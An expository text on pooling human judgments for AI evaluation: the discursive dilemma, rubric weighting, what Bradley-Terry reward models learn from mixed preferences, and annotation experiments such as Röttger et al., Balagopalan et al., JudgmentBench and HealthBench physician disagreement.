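| Evaluator | Accurate? | Not preachy? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel | Yes | No | No |
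| Amira | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority passes the response on each criterion, so a rubric built from majority verdicts would accept it, even though two of the three evaluators would reject it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat it as a general problem for groups and call it the discursive dilemma. In a premise-based procedure, a group votes on each criterion and derives the result from those votes, while in a conclusion-based procedure it votes only on the result. Rubrics with pooled verdicts are premise-based, and reward models trained on majority preferences are close to conclusion-based.

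Majority votes on separate criteria can approve something that every voter opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one although all three workers oppose the purchase. In the same way, a response could get full marks on a three-item rubric even though every evaluator found a fault in it.

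List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give complete and logically consistent group answers if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives every person equal say, and treats every question alike. Treating questions alike means that two questions with the same pattern of votes get the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later result that drops the requirement of equal say. On a rich enough set of connected questions, if a rule must follow unanimous votes and settle each question only from the votes on that question, the only rule left is dictatorship, in which one individual's judgments always become the group's. A developer who has one LLM write and apply the whole rubric has appointed a dictator in this technical sense, and the results contain no discursive dilemma because only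 one evaluator's judgments count.

Majority voting stays consistent if evaluators can be placed in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. This might happen if evaluators differed only in how strict they were. With an odd number of evaluators, the majority's answers are then exactly those of the person in the middle. But this means the score includes only that person's verdicts and leaves out everyone else's.

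### The case for each procedure

The argument for voting on conclusions is that people often agree about what to do for incompatible reasons. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, imagines three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough. If the legislators vote on the reasons one at a time, each reason loses two to one and the habitat goes unprotected. Forcing a group to agree on reasons can also offend people who were content with the decision.

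When a group votes on premises, other people can see its reasons and challenge them, as they can with a written standard. Voting this way also prevents a majority from imposing a result for which it has no reason. But List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about what counts as a premise. Daniel may judge a response preachy because he has already concluded that it would not help the pet's owner, while Ruth treats preachiness as a separate question. A developer who makes preachiness a criterion and helpfulness the verdict has sided with Ruth by assuming that the first can be judged apart from the second.

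When there is a correct answer, the two procedures also differ in how often they produce it. List supposes that each person judges each of two premises correctly with a probability of 0.65. If both premises are true, the chance that one person accepts both is 0.65², or about 0.42. A large group will therefore almost always be wrong if it votes on the conclusion and right if it votes on the premises. This result favours rubrics when evaluators have a long list of facts to check.

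The advantage reverses when people can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. List's example is a committee judging the safety of a space shuttle. For a chatbot, suppose a medical response is dangerous and 60% of evaluators notice, but they split evenly over which of three criteria it fails. Only 20% fail it on each criterion, so it passes all three. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that voting on premises is clearly better if a group wants to reach the right answer for the right reasons. If the group only wants the right answer, voting on conclusions is sometimes, but not usually, more reliable. These results apply to errors, so they don't help a developer decide how to treat Ruth and Daniel's disagreement over the pet question, where neither has made one.

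### How often the procedures disagree

For two criteria and a large group, List reports that the procedures disagree 25% of the time if every combination of verdicts is equally likely. If every probability distribution over those combinations is equally likely instead, they disagree 12.5% of the time. Neither assumption describes real evaluators, and List offers the figures only to show that the dilemma deserves attention.

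The pass rate matters more. If each evaluator passes a response on each of k criteria independently with probability p, the share who pass it on all of them is p^k. When p is above one half and p^k is below it, a large group is almost certain to pass the response by majority vote on every criterion but reject it by majority vote overall. This happens for any p between 0.50 and 0.71 with two criteria, and between 0.50 and about 0.91 with seven. So if 90% of evaluators pass a response on each of seven criteria, only 48% think it meets all seven. Real verdicts are rarely independent, since an evaluator who dislikes a response may mark it down on several criteria, and this makes the two voting procedures agree more often.

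The rubric rewards described earlier avoid some of the difficulty because they add up partial credit instead of requiring every item. If everyone uses the same weights and the developer averages the verdicts without rounding them to a majority yes or no, averaging before or after weighting gives the same score. With equal weights, Ruth's score for the response in the table is 1.0 and the other two give it 0.5, for an average of 0.67. Averaging the verdicts on each criterion first also gives 0.67, but rounding them to majority verdicts first gives 1.00. A developer can avoid this discrepancy by storing the share of evaluators who said yes to each criterion. The average still hides who said what, just as averaging positive and negative survey ratings of a criterion can suggest indifference when people feel strongly in opposite directions.

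Averaging can distort scores once people use different weights. Suppose Ruth gives 0.8 of the weight to avoiding harm and 0.2 to answering the question, and Daniel does the reverse. A response mentions only one mild method. Ruth decides that it answers the question but does harm. Daniel decides that it does no harm but is too thin to count as an answer. Each therefore scores it 0.2. If the developer averages their weights and their verdicts separately, all the averages are 0.5 and so is the pooled score, which is more than twice the score either of them gave. The pooled rubric overrates a response when people are strictest about the criteria they care about most, and underrates it when they are most lenient about those criteria.

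### When different weights change the ranking

Ruth and Daniel could also agree on every verdict and differ only in their weights. How much this matters depends on whether the same responses tend to do well on both criteria. Let w and v be the two evaluators' lists of weights, and let S be the covariance matrix of the criteria, a table of how much each criterion varies across responses and how far each pair of criteria rises and falls together. The correlation between the two evaluators' total scores is

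w′Sv / √(w′Sw · v′Sv).

If Ruth weights two criteria at 0.8 and 0.2, Daniel weights them at 0.2 and 0.8, and the criteria have equal variance and correlation r, the formula gives a correlation of (0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r) between their overall scores. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, this correlation determines how often Ruth and Daniel would prefer different responses in a random pair.

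| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the evaluators' scores | Pairs on which they choose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 34% |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 51% |

In the first row, a developer could use either person's weights, or the average of the two, and seldom upset anyone. In the last row, the developer could infer almost nothing about Daniel's ranking from Ruth's, even though they have the same criteria and agree on every verdict.

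Psychologists worked out much of this while comparing formulas with expert judgment. Dawes describes a study in which 80 graduate students tried to predict the grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions correlated with the grades at 0.33 on average. A weighted sum fitted to each student's predictions did better, at 0.50, because it applied the student's approach consistently. But random weights with the right signs reached 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it.

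In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved a related result about predicting an outcome from several uncorrelated measures. If the best weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 reduces accuracy very little. Wainer puts the expected loss at 1/96 of the outcome's variance for each measure. The calculation omits a factor of two, so the correct figure is 1/48, but the expected loss with three measures is still only about 6% of the variance. Wainer adds that positive correlations between the measures make equal weights even safer.

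These results don't give developers a general reason to stop arguing about weights, because they depend on conditions that contested prompts often break. Dawes says that different weighted sums agree closely as long as the criteria are not negatively correlated, but even when the criteria are uncorrelated, agreement depends on how much the weights differ. Dawes's example, weights of 2 to 1 against 1 to 2, gives a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for Ruth and Daniel's more extreme weights. Wainer also tells researchers to discard any measure whose direction they don't know. For a chatbot, this would mean dropping criteria such as humour, detail or willingness to discuss a risky subject, because some evaluators count them as merits and others as faults. The remaining rubric would work smoothly, but it would exclude much of what people disagree about.

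Ruth and Daniel's weights also have no outcome to predict, whereas a student's grades eventually show whose formula was better. Dawes recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's professional fulfilment decades later, but still assumes that everyone is trying to predict the same thing.

One of Dawes's cases did involve a dispute over values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with one more likely to stop a person from shooting back, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullet would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered and arrived at three criteria: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally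 and found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the standard one. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

That compromise succeeded largely because the bullet in use was worse than an available alternative on every count, so nobody had to give anything up. Only eight bullets had no alternative that beat them on every count, and choosing among those eight meant trading stopping power against injury. Equal weights were not neutral in that trade, because the two risks were almost perfectly correlated and counting them separately gave harm about two thirds of the total weight. Anyone who splits one concern into two criteria in a rubric also gives that concern extra weight, often without noticing.

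Improving a chatbot can make the choice of weights matter more. Once training has removed responses that are bad in every way, a remaining response that is weak on one criterion is probably strong on another. Suppose two criteria are uncorrelated across all the responses a chatbot might give, both follow a normal distribution, and the developer keeps the top tenth by equally weighted score. Among those responses, the criteria correlate at about −0.71. The correlation between Ruth's and Daniel's scores falls from 0.47 to −0.36, so they now usually prefer different responses. A developer who found that the weights hardly mattered for a weak chatbot should test them again on a better one.

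### How often criteria conflict

*Multi-Crit*, a benchmark by Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), offers some evidence on how often real criteria conflict. Each item has an image, a question about it and two responses from AI models. Annotators compared the responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, factual accuracy or clarity. In 315 of the 425 items, at least one pair of criteria favoured different responses. These were 206 of the 299 open-ended items (68.9%) and 109 of the 126 reasoning items (86.5%), with 782 conflicting pairs of criteria in total.

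Those percentages greatly overstate how common conflict is, because Xiong and colleagues selected for it. They started with 3,538 pairs of responses and removed most of those with very different lengths. For reasoning questions, they kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. They then discarded every pair where three judge models agreed on the better response, which left 707. After human annotation, they kept mainly the pairs with conflicts. The final 315 are 9% of the original pool, so at least that share had conflicting criteria. The true share is probably higher, since nobody annotated the discarded pairs criterion by criterion, but the benchmark can't show how much higher.

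It is more informative about which criteria conflict. In open-ended tasks, avoiding invented details conflicted most often with completeness and with expressive writing. In reasoning tasks, exploring alternatives conflicted with being concise. One item is a question about a surreal picture of a beer bottle pouring out a pool with two women in it. The first response won on creativity and avoiding invented details, while the second won on completeness and clarity. If all the wins are the same size, weighting the criteria equally produces a tie, and any other weighting could decide the winner.

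The annotators were nine computer science doctoral students who had discussed sample cases until they agreed on how to read the criteria. Their average kappa was 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning tasks, and the researchers then removed most of the remaining disagreements. So people with the same training can agree that one response is more complete and the other more accurate without settling which is better overall. Multi-Crit does not record how these annotators would have weighted the criteria, but it identifies responses for which different weights could change the result. A developer could use the same method to find the prompts on which to ask more people.

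### What pooled preferences hide

Holistic preferences avoid the choice of weights, but they still need pooling. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when its data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who the annotator was or which criterion the annotator had in mind. They call this hidden context. They proved that the model then ranks responses by Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule. Here it means a response's average chance of winning when a random evaluator compares it with another response.

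This happens because training fits the rewards so that each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank responses by their actual win rates, regardless of which evaluators supplied the wins.

Suppose ten evaluators compare three responses to the pet question: the warning, the list and a flat refusal. Six share Daniel's view and rank the list first, the warning second and the refusal third. Four share Ruth's and rank the warning first, the refusal second and the list third. The list beats each of the others by six votes to four, so its average win rate is 0.6. The warning loses to the list by four votes to six but beats the refusal by ten to zero, so its average win rate is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks the warning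 first, although most evaluators prefer the list. Its best-fitting rewards imply that 42% of evaluators would choose the list over the warning, but 60% actually do.

If the developer had never included the refusal, the list would have won. The result depends on which alternatives are in the data, even though nobody has changed their mind about the warning or the list. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, notes that an election has a fixed set of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous range of responses, which change as developers collect more data.

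Borda counts also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 20. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but the reward model learns to leave the information out because four in five users prefer that. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but the votes would be the same. This is why, as the researchers proved, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. A rubric could give the information a large weight, but only if someone thought to include it and asked the students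 who need it.

Pooling works much better when the hidden variation is random noise. If the noise is independent and similar for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average value to evaluators, as intended. The ranking goes wrong when the variation belongs to groups or criteria that favour particular responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof also assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a reward that can take any value for each response. Real reward models generalise across prompts from limited data, often with only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count is the same as the majority vote.

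Both ways of pooling also reward strategic answers. If the six evaluators who share Daniel's view pretended to prefer the refusal to the warning, the warning's average win rate would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, and the list would win with 0.6. Under a rubric with majority verdicts, Daniel could make the response he found accurate but preachy lose by calling it inaccurate. A colleague could check that verdict against the facts, but a false preference is much harder to detect.

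Pooling preference data can hide differences between criteria as well as differences between people. In one widely used dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined one for 25.1%. The researchers note that a developer could train a separate model for each criterion and combine them openly, but only if the data recorded which criterion each annotator used. Their own method, distributional preference learning, doesn't need that record because it predicts a spread of scores for each response. A rubric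 provides the record if the developer stores the verdicts by criterion and by evaluator instead of just the total.

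## Experiments that change how the question is put to people

A developer who stores each evaluator's verdict on each criterion has a record of where they disagree, but that record could mislead if the criteria changed how the evaluators judged. Researchers have tested this by giving similar groups of people the same items with different instructions. Detailed guidelines made people agree much more. Verdicts based on answers to separate factual questions were harsher than verdicts from asking people directly about the same rule. The main experiments used tweets, photographs and online comments, but a few newer ones used AI-written text.

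### Asking for an opinion or for a standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should decide beforehand whether they want annotators' opinions. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views and the dataset works like a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, guidelines set out one belief and annotators apply it, even if they disagree. A researcher studying what different groups find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets were built without a clear choice between the two, so the datasets neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

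The choice affects what a developer does about disagreement. In a descriptive dataset, a split vote may be what the researcher wanted to find. In a prescriptive one, it means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, so the developer corrects the labels or rewrites the guidelines. Rubrics are prescriptive. If Ruth and Daniel disagreed about whether the list of mild methods "discourages harm to the animal", a developer would normally add a sentence explaining what counts as harm. This would remove their disagreement from the data, along with one of their views. Preference datasets are often a mixture, because annotators give their own opinions and the developer keeps only the majority's.

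Both paradigms have practical problems. An accurate survey of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators for every item, and one toxicity study that recruited 641 people covered only 15 items. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, so annotators use their own judgment for the rest.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK, randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They also put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting this to increase disagreement.

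| Group | What annotators were asked | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The figures imply that chance agreement was similar in all three groups, between 0.67 and 0.71, so a change in the mix of labels doesn't explain the rise in kappa. If the percentages count matching pairs of annotators, as this version of kappa does, the descriptive group agreed about as much as it would have with a 17–3 split on every post. The prescriptive group agreed slightly more than it would have with a 19–1 split on every post.

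The control group is the most informative one for rubrics. Its definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or someone for belonging to one. That is close to a two-item checklist, yet these annotators agreed no more than the people who gave personal opinions. The posts that divided annotators also didn't differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with few instructions apply their own views, presumably by deciding for themselves what "abusive" means. A rubric item such as "is clear" probably leaves evaluators about as much freedom as this definition did, while "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" leaves almost none.

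Röttger and colleagues credit the detailed guidelines with the higher agreement. But the prescriptive group's prompt, unlike the control group's, also asked for objective judgments and told annotators to disregard their personal feelings, which may explain some of the increase.

### Compliance and belief

The experiment is good evidence that people can apply a standard they may not share, but it isn't evidence that the guidelines changed anyone's mind, because the researchers never asked the prescriptive group what they personally thought of the posts. An annotator could have found a post hateful but marked it as not hateful because it fell outside the criteria.

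The jump in kappa also does not prove that the earlier differences were noise, because any sufficiently explicit rule will produce agreement, even an arbitrary one. If the guidelines had told annotators to mark a post as hateful whenever it contained an even number of words, kappa might have been higher still. LLM judges can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made the judges agree more with one another about summaries, but no more with human experts.

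The prescriptive group's results suggest that carelessness explains little of the descriptive group's disagreement. If the prescriptive annotators all shared one standard and differed only through random slips, each would have slipped on about 3% of posts to produce their disagreement rate of about 6% (2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.06). If the descriptive annotators were equally careful, slips would explain only about 6 of their 26 percentage points of disagreement.

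The other 20 points could come from settled differences of opinion or from people wavering over borderline posts, as Abercrombie and colleagues' workers often did over their items. A researcher could test this by asking the prescriptive group for their personal views after the last post, and again a month later. If kappa fell back towards 0.20 and most people gave the same answers both times, the guidelines would have been hiding real differences of opinion.

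### Asking about facts or about a rule

Röttger and colleagues asked for a single verdict on each post, even when they gave detailed guidelines. With a rubric, evaluators instead judge each criterion separately, and a formula determines the verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with four invented rules. Each rule listed three features, and an object broke the rule if it had any of them.

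| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when people answered separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
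| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every one of them in each condition. In the descriptive condition, participants answered three yes/no questions about the features without seeing the rule. The researchers then recorded a violation if a participant had said yes to any of them. In what the paper calls the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the object broke it and then marked which features justified their answer. (The word "descriptive" here means a question about facts, not a request for personal opinion as it does for Röttger and colleagues.)

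Each rule depended only on its three features, so the two conditions should have given the same results, but the separate questions produced more violations in all four settings. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions, in one direction or the other, by about 10 percentage points for the average item of clothing or comment and 20 for the average meal or dog.

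Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each object individually. The share with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals. Among contentious objects, where at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest, it reached 63.3% for meals. The comments figure is much weaker evidence than the meals figure, since a test at this threshold can flag up to 5% of objects when there is no real difference. The test probably missed many real differences among meals, because with 20 people in each condition, a 10–10 split has to become about 16–4 before the test detects the change.

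The researchers did not strictly randomize participants. They released the work for each condition in successive batches on a crowdsourcing site and prevented anyone who had done one condition from doing another in the same setting. People who took the early batches may therefore have differed from those who came later. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age and gender, which they knew for some of the 3,373 participants. The lack of strict randomization makes the exact sizes less certain, but differences in who was online are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points or more.

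Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether participants in the descriptive condition had lacked context. Someone asked about "high skin exposure", for example, might have been thinking of a party rather than an office. They added a condition in which people answered the same factual questions after being told the setting, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The answers still differed significantly from direct verdicts overall, and on as many as half of the contentious objects. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, the share of objects with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10% when context was added.

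### Why separate questions produced harsher verdicts

This is partly because a single yes was enough for a violation, so small changes in how people answered could add up. Suppose 20% of people say yes to each of three features, independently of one another. Then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, will say yes to at least one. If the figure for each feature falls by 5 points, to 15%, the share who say yes to at least one falls by 10 points, to 39%.

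That leaves the question of why people who knew the rule said yes less often in the first place, as they did for 11 of the 12 features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a mistake when it could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a harmless error until it costs the owner an apartment. One way to express the idea is that a person says yes when the probability that the feature is present exceeds

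C_wrong yes / (C_wrong yes + C_wrong no),

where each C is the cost of that mistake. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a wrong yes is twice as bad, it rises to two thirds. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large would then say yes to the factual question and no to the one about the rule. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they did check two others on part of the data. Asking whether an object complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke it, made no significant difference. Nor did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before them.

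That check on order suggests that knowing the rule for combining answers may matter more than answering in pieces. If so, a developer could reduce the gap by telling evaluators the rule, but this would also make it easier for them to answer strategically.

Separate questions may not always make verdicts harsher. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a study in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. The direction of the effect could also depend on the kind of criterion. If people say yes more readily when their answer seems to have no consequences, a list of faults will lower the final score and a list of merits will raise it.

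The separate questions were also a poor measure of how much people disagreed. Suppose 50% of people call one dog large and 80% call another large, and size is the only way either dog could break the rule. If people differed only about the facts, the same percentages would say the dogs broke the rule. But suppose that knowing the rule lowers these figures to 20% and 50%. The chance that two people disagree about the first dog is then 0.50 on the factual question and 0.32 on the rule. For the second dog, it is 0.32 and 0.50. Asking only about facts would therefore overstate disagreement about whether the first dog broke the rule and understate it for the second.

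These numbers are invented, but Balagopalan and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch. Direct verdicts often differed from the factual answers by more than sampling error could explain, usually by being more lenient. A developer who stores every evaluator's answer to every criterion may therefore still not know how many evaluators would reject a response. The researchers conclude that people judge violations holistically, in a way that doesn't divide neatly into facts and a rule. McDowell's broader claim was about moral outlooks that nobody could write down in full, whereas the rules in this study were complete and only a few lines long.

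### What classifiers learned from the labels

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on direct verdicts about new objects. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, using the factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although these results varied a good deal between training runs.

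This test treats the direct verdicts as correct, which favours a classifier trained on verdicts of the same kind. It shows that developers can't swap one kind of label for the other, but it doesn't show which kind they should prefer. A landlord could reasonably say that a rule against large dogs should apply to every large dog, including those that a sympathetic judge would excuse. A tenant could reply that such leniency is part of good judgment. A developer faces the same choice when people rate a response higher overall than their answers on the individual criteria would imply.

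The experiment also differs from grading chatbots with rubrics. The participants were crowdworkers in the United States and Canada, the rules were simple and invented, and none of the objects was a language model's response. The researchers also selected objects in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary data. The most important difference is that a single yes decided the outcome, whereas changing one verdict in the sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier moves the score by 6% to 19% of the total. The results therefore apply most directly to rubrics that reject a response for failing any single requirement.

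### Comparisons on text written by AI

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to a chatbot's work. They asked 51 lawyers to evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about restrictions before a merger. For each task, the researchers told a model to write excellent, good and intermediate versions. The lawyers alternated from one task to the next between scoring three versions with a rubric written by legal experts and choosing the better version in each pair. The method they started with was random.

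The lawyers favoured the version meant to be better in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but gave it the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring with a rubric took 4.7. On about three quarters of the criteria, versions of different quality received the same number of points, so the rubrics often missed whatever the lawyers were responding to when they compared whole documents.

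The lawyers may have been responding largely to length. The version meant to be excellent was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again, after the researchers replaced the weaker version with one longer than the excellent version. Preference for the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance, and the excellent version would win 57% of comparisons between documents of equal length. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of documents. Longer legal analysis may also be better analysis, so some of the effect of length could be legitimate.

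The study was designed to find which method recovers a known order, so it counts every departure from that order as a failure. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the version meant to be better in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have preferred shorter memos because they know what busy clients read. Either would lower the score, so the score can't show which explanation is right. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

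The data can't show which method preserves more disagreement either. Lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, and more than one lawyer compared the same pair in only three cases. When the researchers grouped comparisons by task and intended quality, two lawyers made matching choices 55.3% of the time. That is close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better version (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). To separate stable preferences from mistakes, a researcher would need to assign evaluators at random to the two methods, have many of them judge the same contested responses, and have them all repeat the judgments later.

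Comparing one person's answers under both methods removes differences between people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using an existing dataset in which three experts scored 250 AI responses. The experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered a yes/no question about each part of the instructions. Kendall's tau between the overall scores and the share of yes answers was 0.534. Tau is 1 when two sets of scores rank every pair of responses in the same order and −1 when they rank every pair in opposite orders. If there were no ties, 0.534 would mean the two methods ranked about 77% of pairs in the same order and 23% in opposite orders.

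These experts used the same criteria in both cases, so the gap probably does not come from their choice of criteria. Weighting is a more plausible cause, because the share of yes answers counts every requirement equally, while an expert may think that one failure ruins a response and another hardly matters. Ordinary inconsistency would also lower tau, and the comparison does not distinguish its effect from that of weighting.

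A poor rubric can also lead evaluators to judgments they wouldn't make with a better one. In *RubricBench* (2026), two annotators chose the better response in 100 pairs, using rubrics written by people and rubrics written by a language model. With the model's rubrics, they matched the benchmark's answer only 61% of the time, significantly less often than with the human ones. As with the hate speech guidelines, the annotators' answers depended heavily on the standard they were given. The experiment compared two kinds of rubric, so it can't show how the annotators would have judged without one.

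Holistic questions can steer people too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment outside language models that changed only the wording of the question people answered when giving preferences. When the wording was chosen to fit a particular formula for how people form preferences, a system trained on the answers learned near-optimal behaviour more often than it did with neutral wording. Layout may matter as well. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to different arrangements of the same questions about tweets, and found that models trained on the resulting labels performed differently. Ruth and Daniel might both choose the warning if a developer asked which response was safer, and both choose the list if the developer asked which one better answered the user, so a dataset built from either question would record them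 as agreeing.

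## Where disagreement sits in expert grading and preference data

A developer can't reword the questions behind an existing dataset, but if the data record who gave each verdict, the developer can check whether particular people, criteria or responses account for the disagreement. Researchers have done this for physicians who graded medical answers against fixed criteria, and others have looked for the causes of disagreement in holistic comparisons. The physicians were about equally strict, but this doesn't show that experts share a standard, because equally strict physicians can still fail different responses.

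### Dividing up the variance

If every yes counts as 1 and every no as 0, a dataset in which 77% of the verdicts are yeses has a variance of 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. A variance decomposition divides that total among possible sources. Part of the variance is attributed to the evaluators if some pass many more responses than others, and part to the criteria if some are much harder to meet than others. The variance not attributed to any named source is called the residual.

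Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised terms for the part of disagreement that comes from evaluators in *Noise* (2021), and Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues apply them to doctors in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025). Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they respond to particular cases, after allowing for their average strictness. Some pattern noise is stable, so it recurs when the same person sees the same case again. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure.

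Suppose Ruth and Daniel check 100 responses against the criterion "discourages harm to the animal" and disagree on 20. If Ruth passes 60, and Daniel passes those 60 and 20 more, the disagreement is all level noise. If each passes 70, including ten that the other fails, they are equally strict and the disagreement is all pattern noise. The pattern noise is stable if they would disagree on the same 20 responses next month, and occasion noise if they would disagree on a different 20.

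Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" for variation they regard as unwanted. If Ruth and Daniel have settled and reasonable but different ideas of harm, their disagreement is stable pattern noise in Kahneman's terms, but it is also legitimate disagreement in the sense used here. Decomposing the variation can show how stable a difference is, but not whether it should be removed.

### Physicians grading against fixed criteria

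OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, in 2025. Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. *RubricsTree* (2026) used these criteria to reward a model during training. It describes them as behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies, and calls them "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters".

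Physicians who applied the criteria disagreed more than that description suggests. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes/no verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one response to one conversation, judged on one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

| Source | Share of variance in verdicts | Typical distance from the average pass rate |
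|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% | 7 points |
| Which criterion it was about | 15.8% | 17 points |
| Residual | 81.8% | – |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. But it also contains differences on which the physicians agree, because the model has no term for the case. For example, if one response tells a patient to go to hospital, another doesn't, and every physician grades them accordingly, the difference between those verdicts goes into the residual.

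A rough correction based on the published figures still supports the main finding that few of these disagreements arise because some physicians are stricter than others. Two physicians who grade the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, so it is 0.11, or 61% of the total variance. The criteria account for another 16%, which leaves about 23% for differences between cases that physicians agree about. General strictness accounts for 2.4 of the 61 percentage points, or about 4% of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

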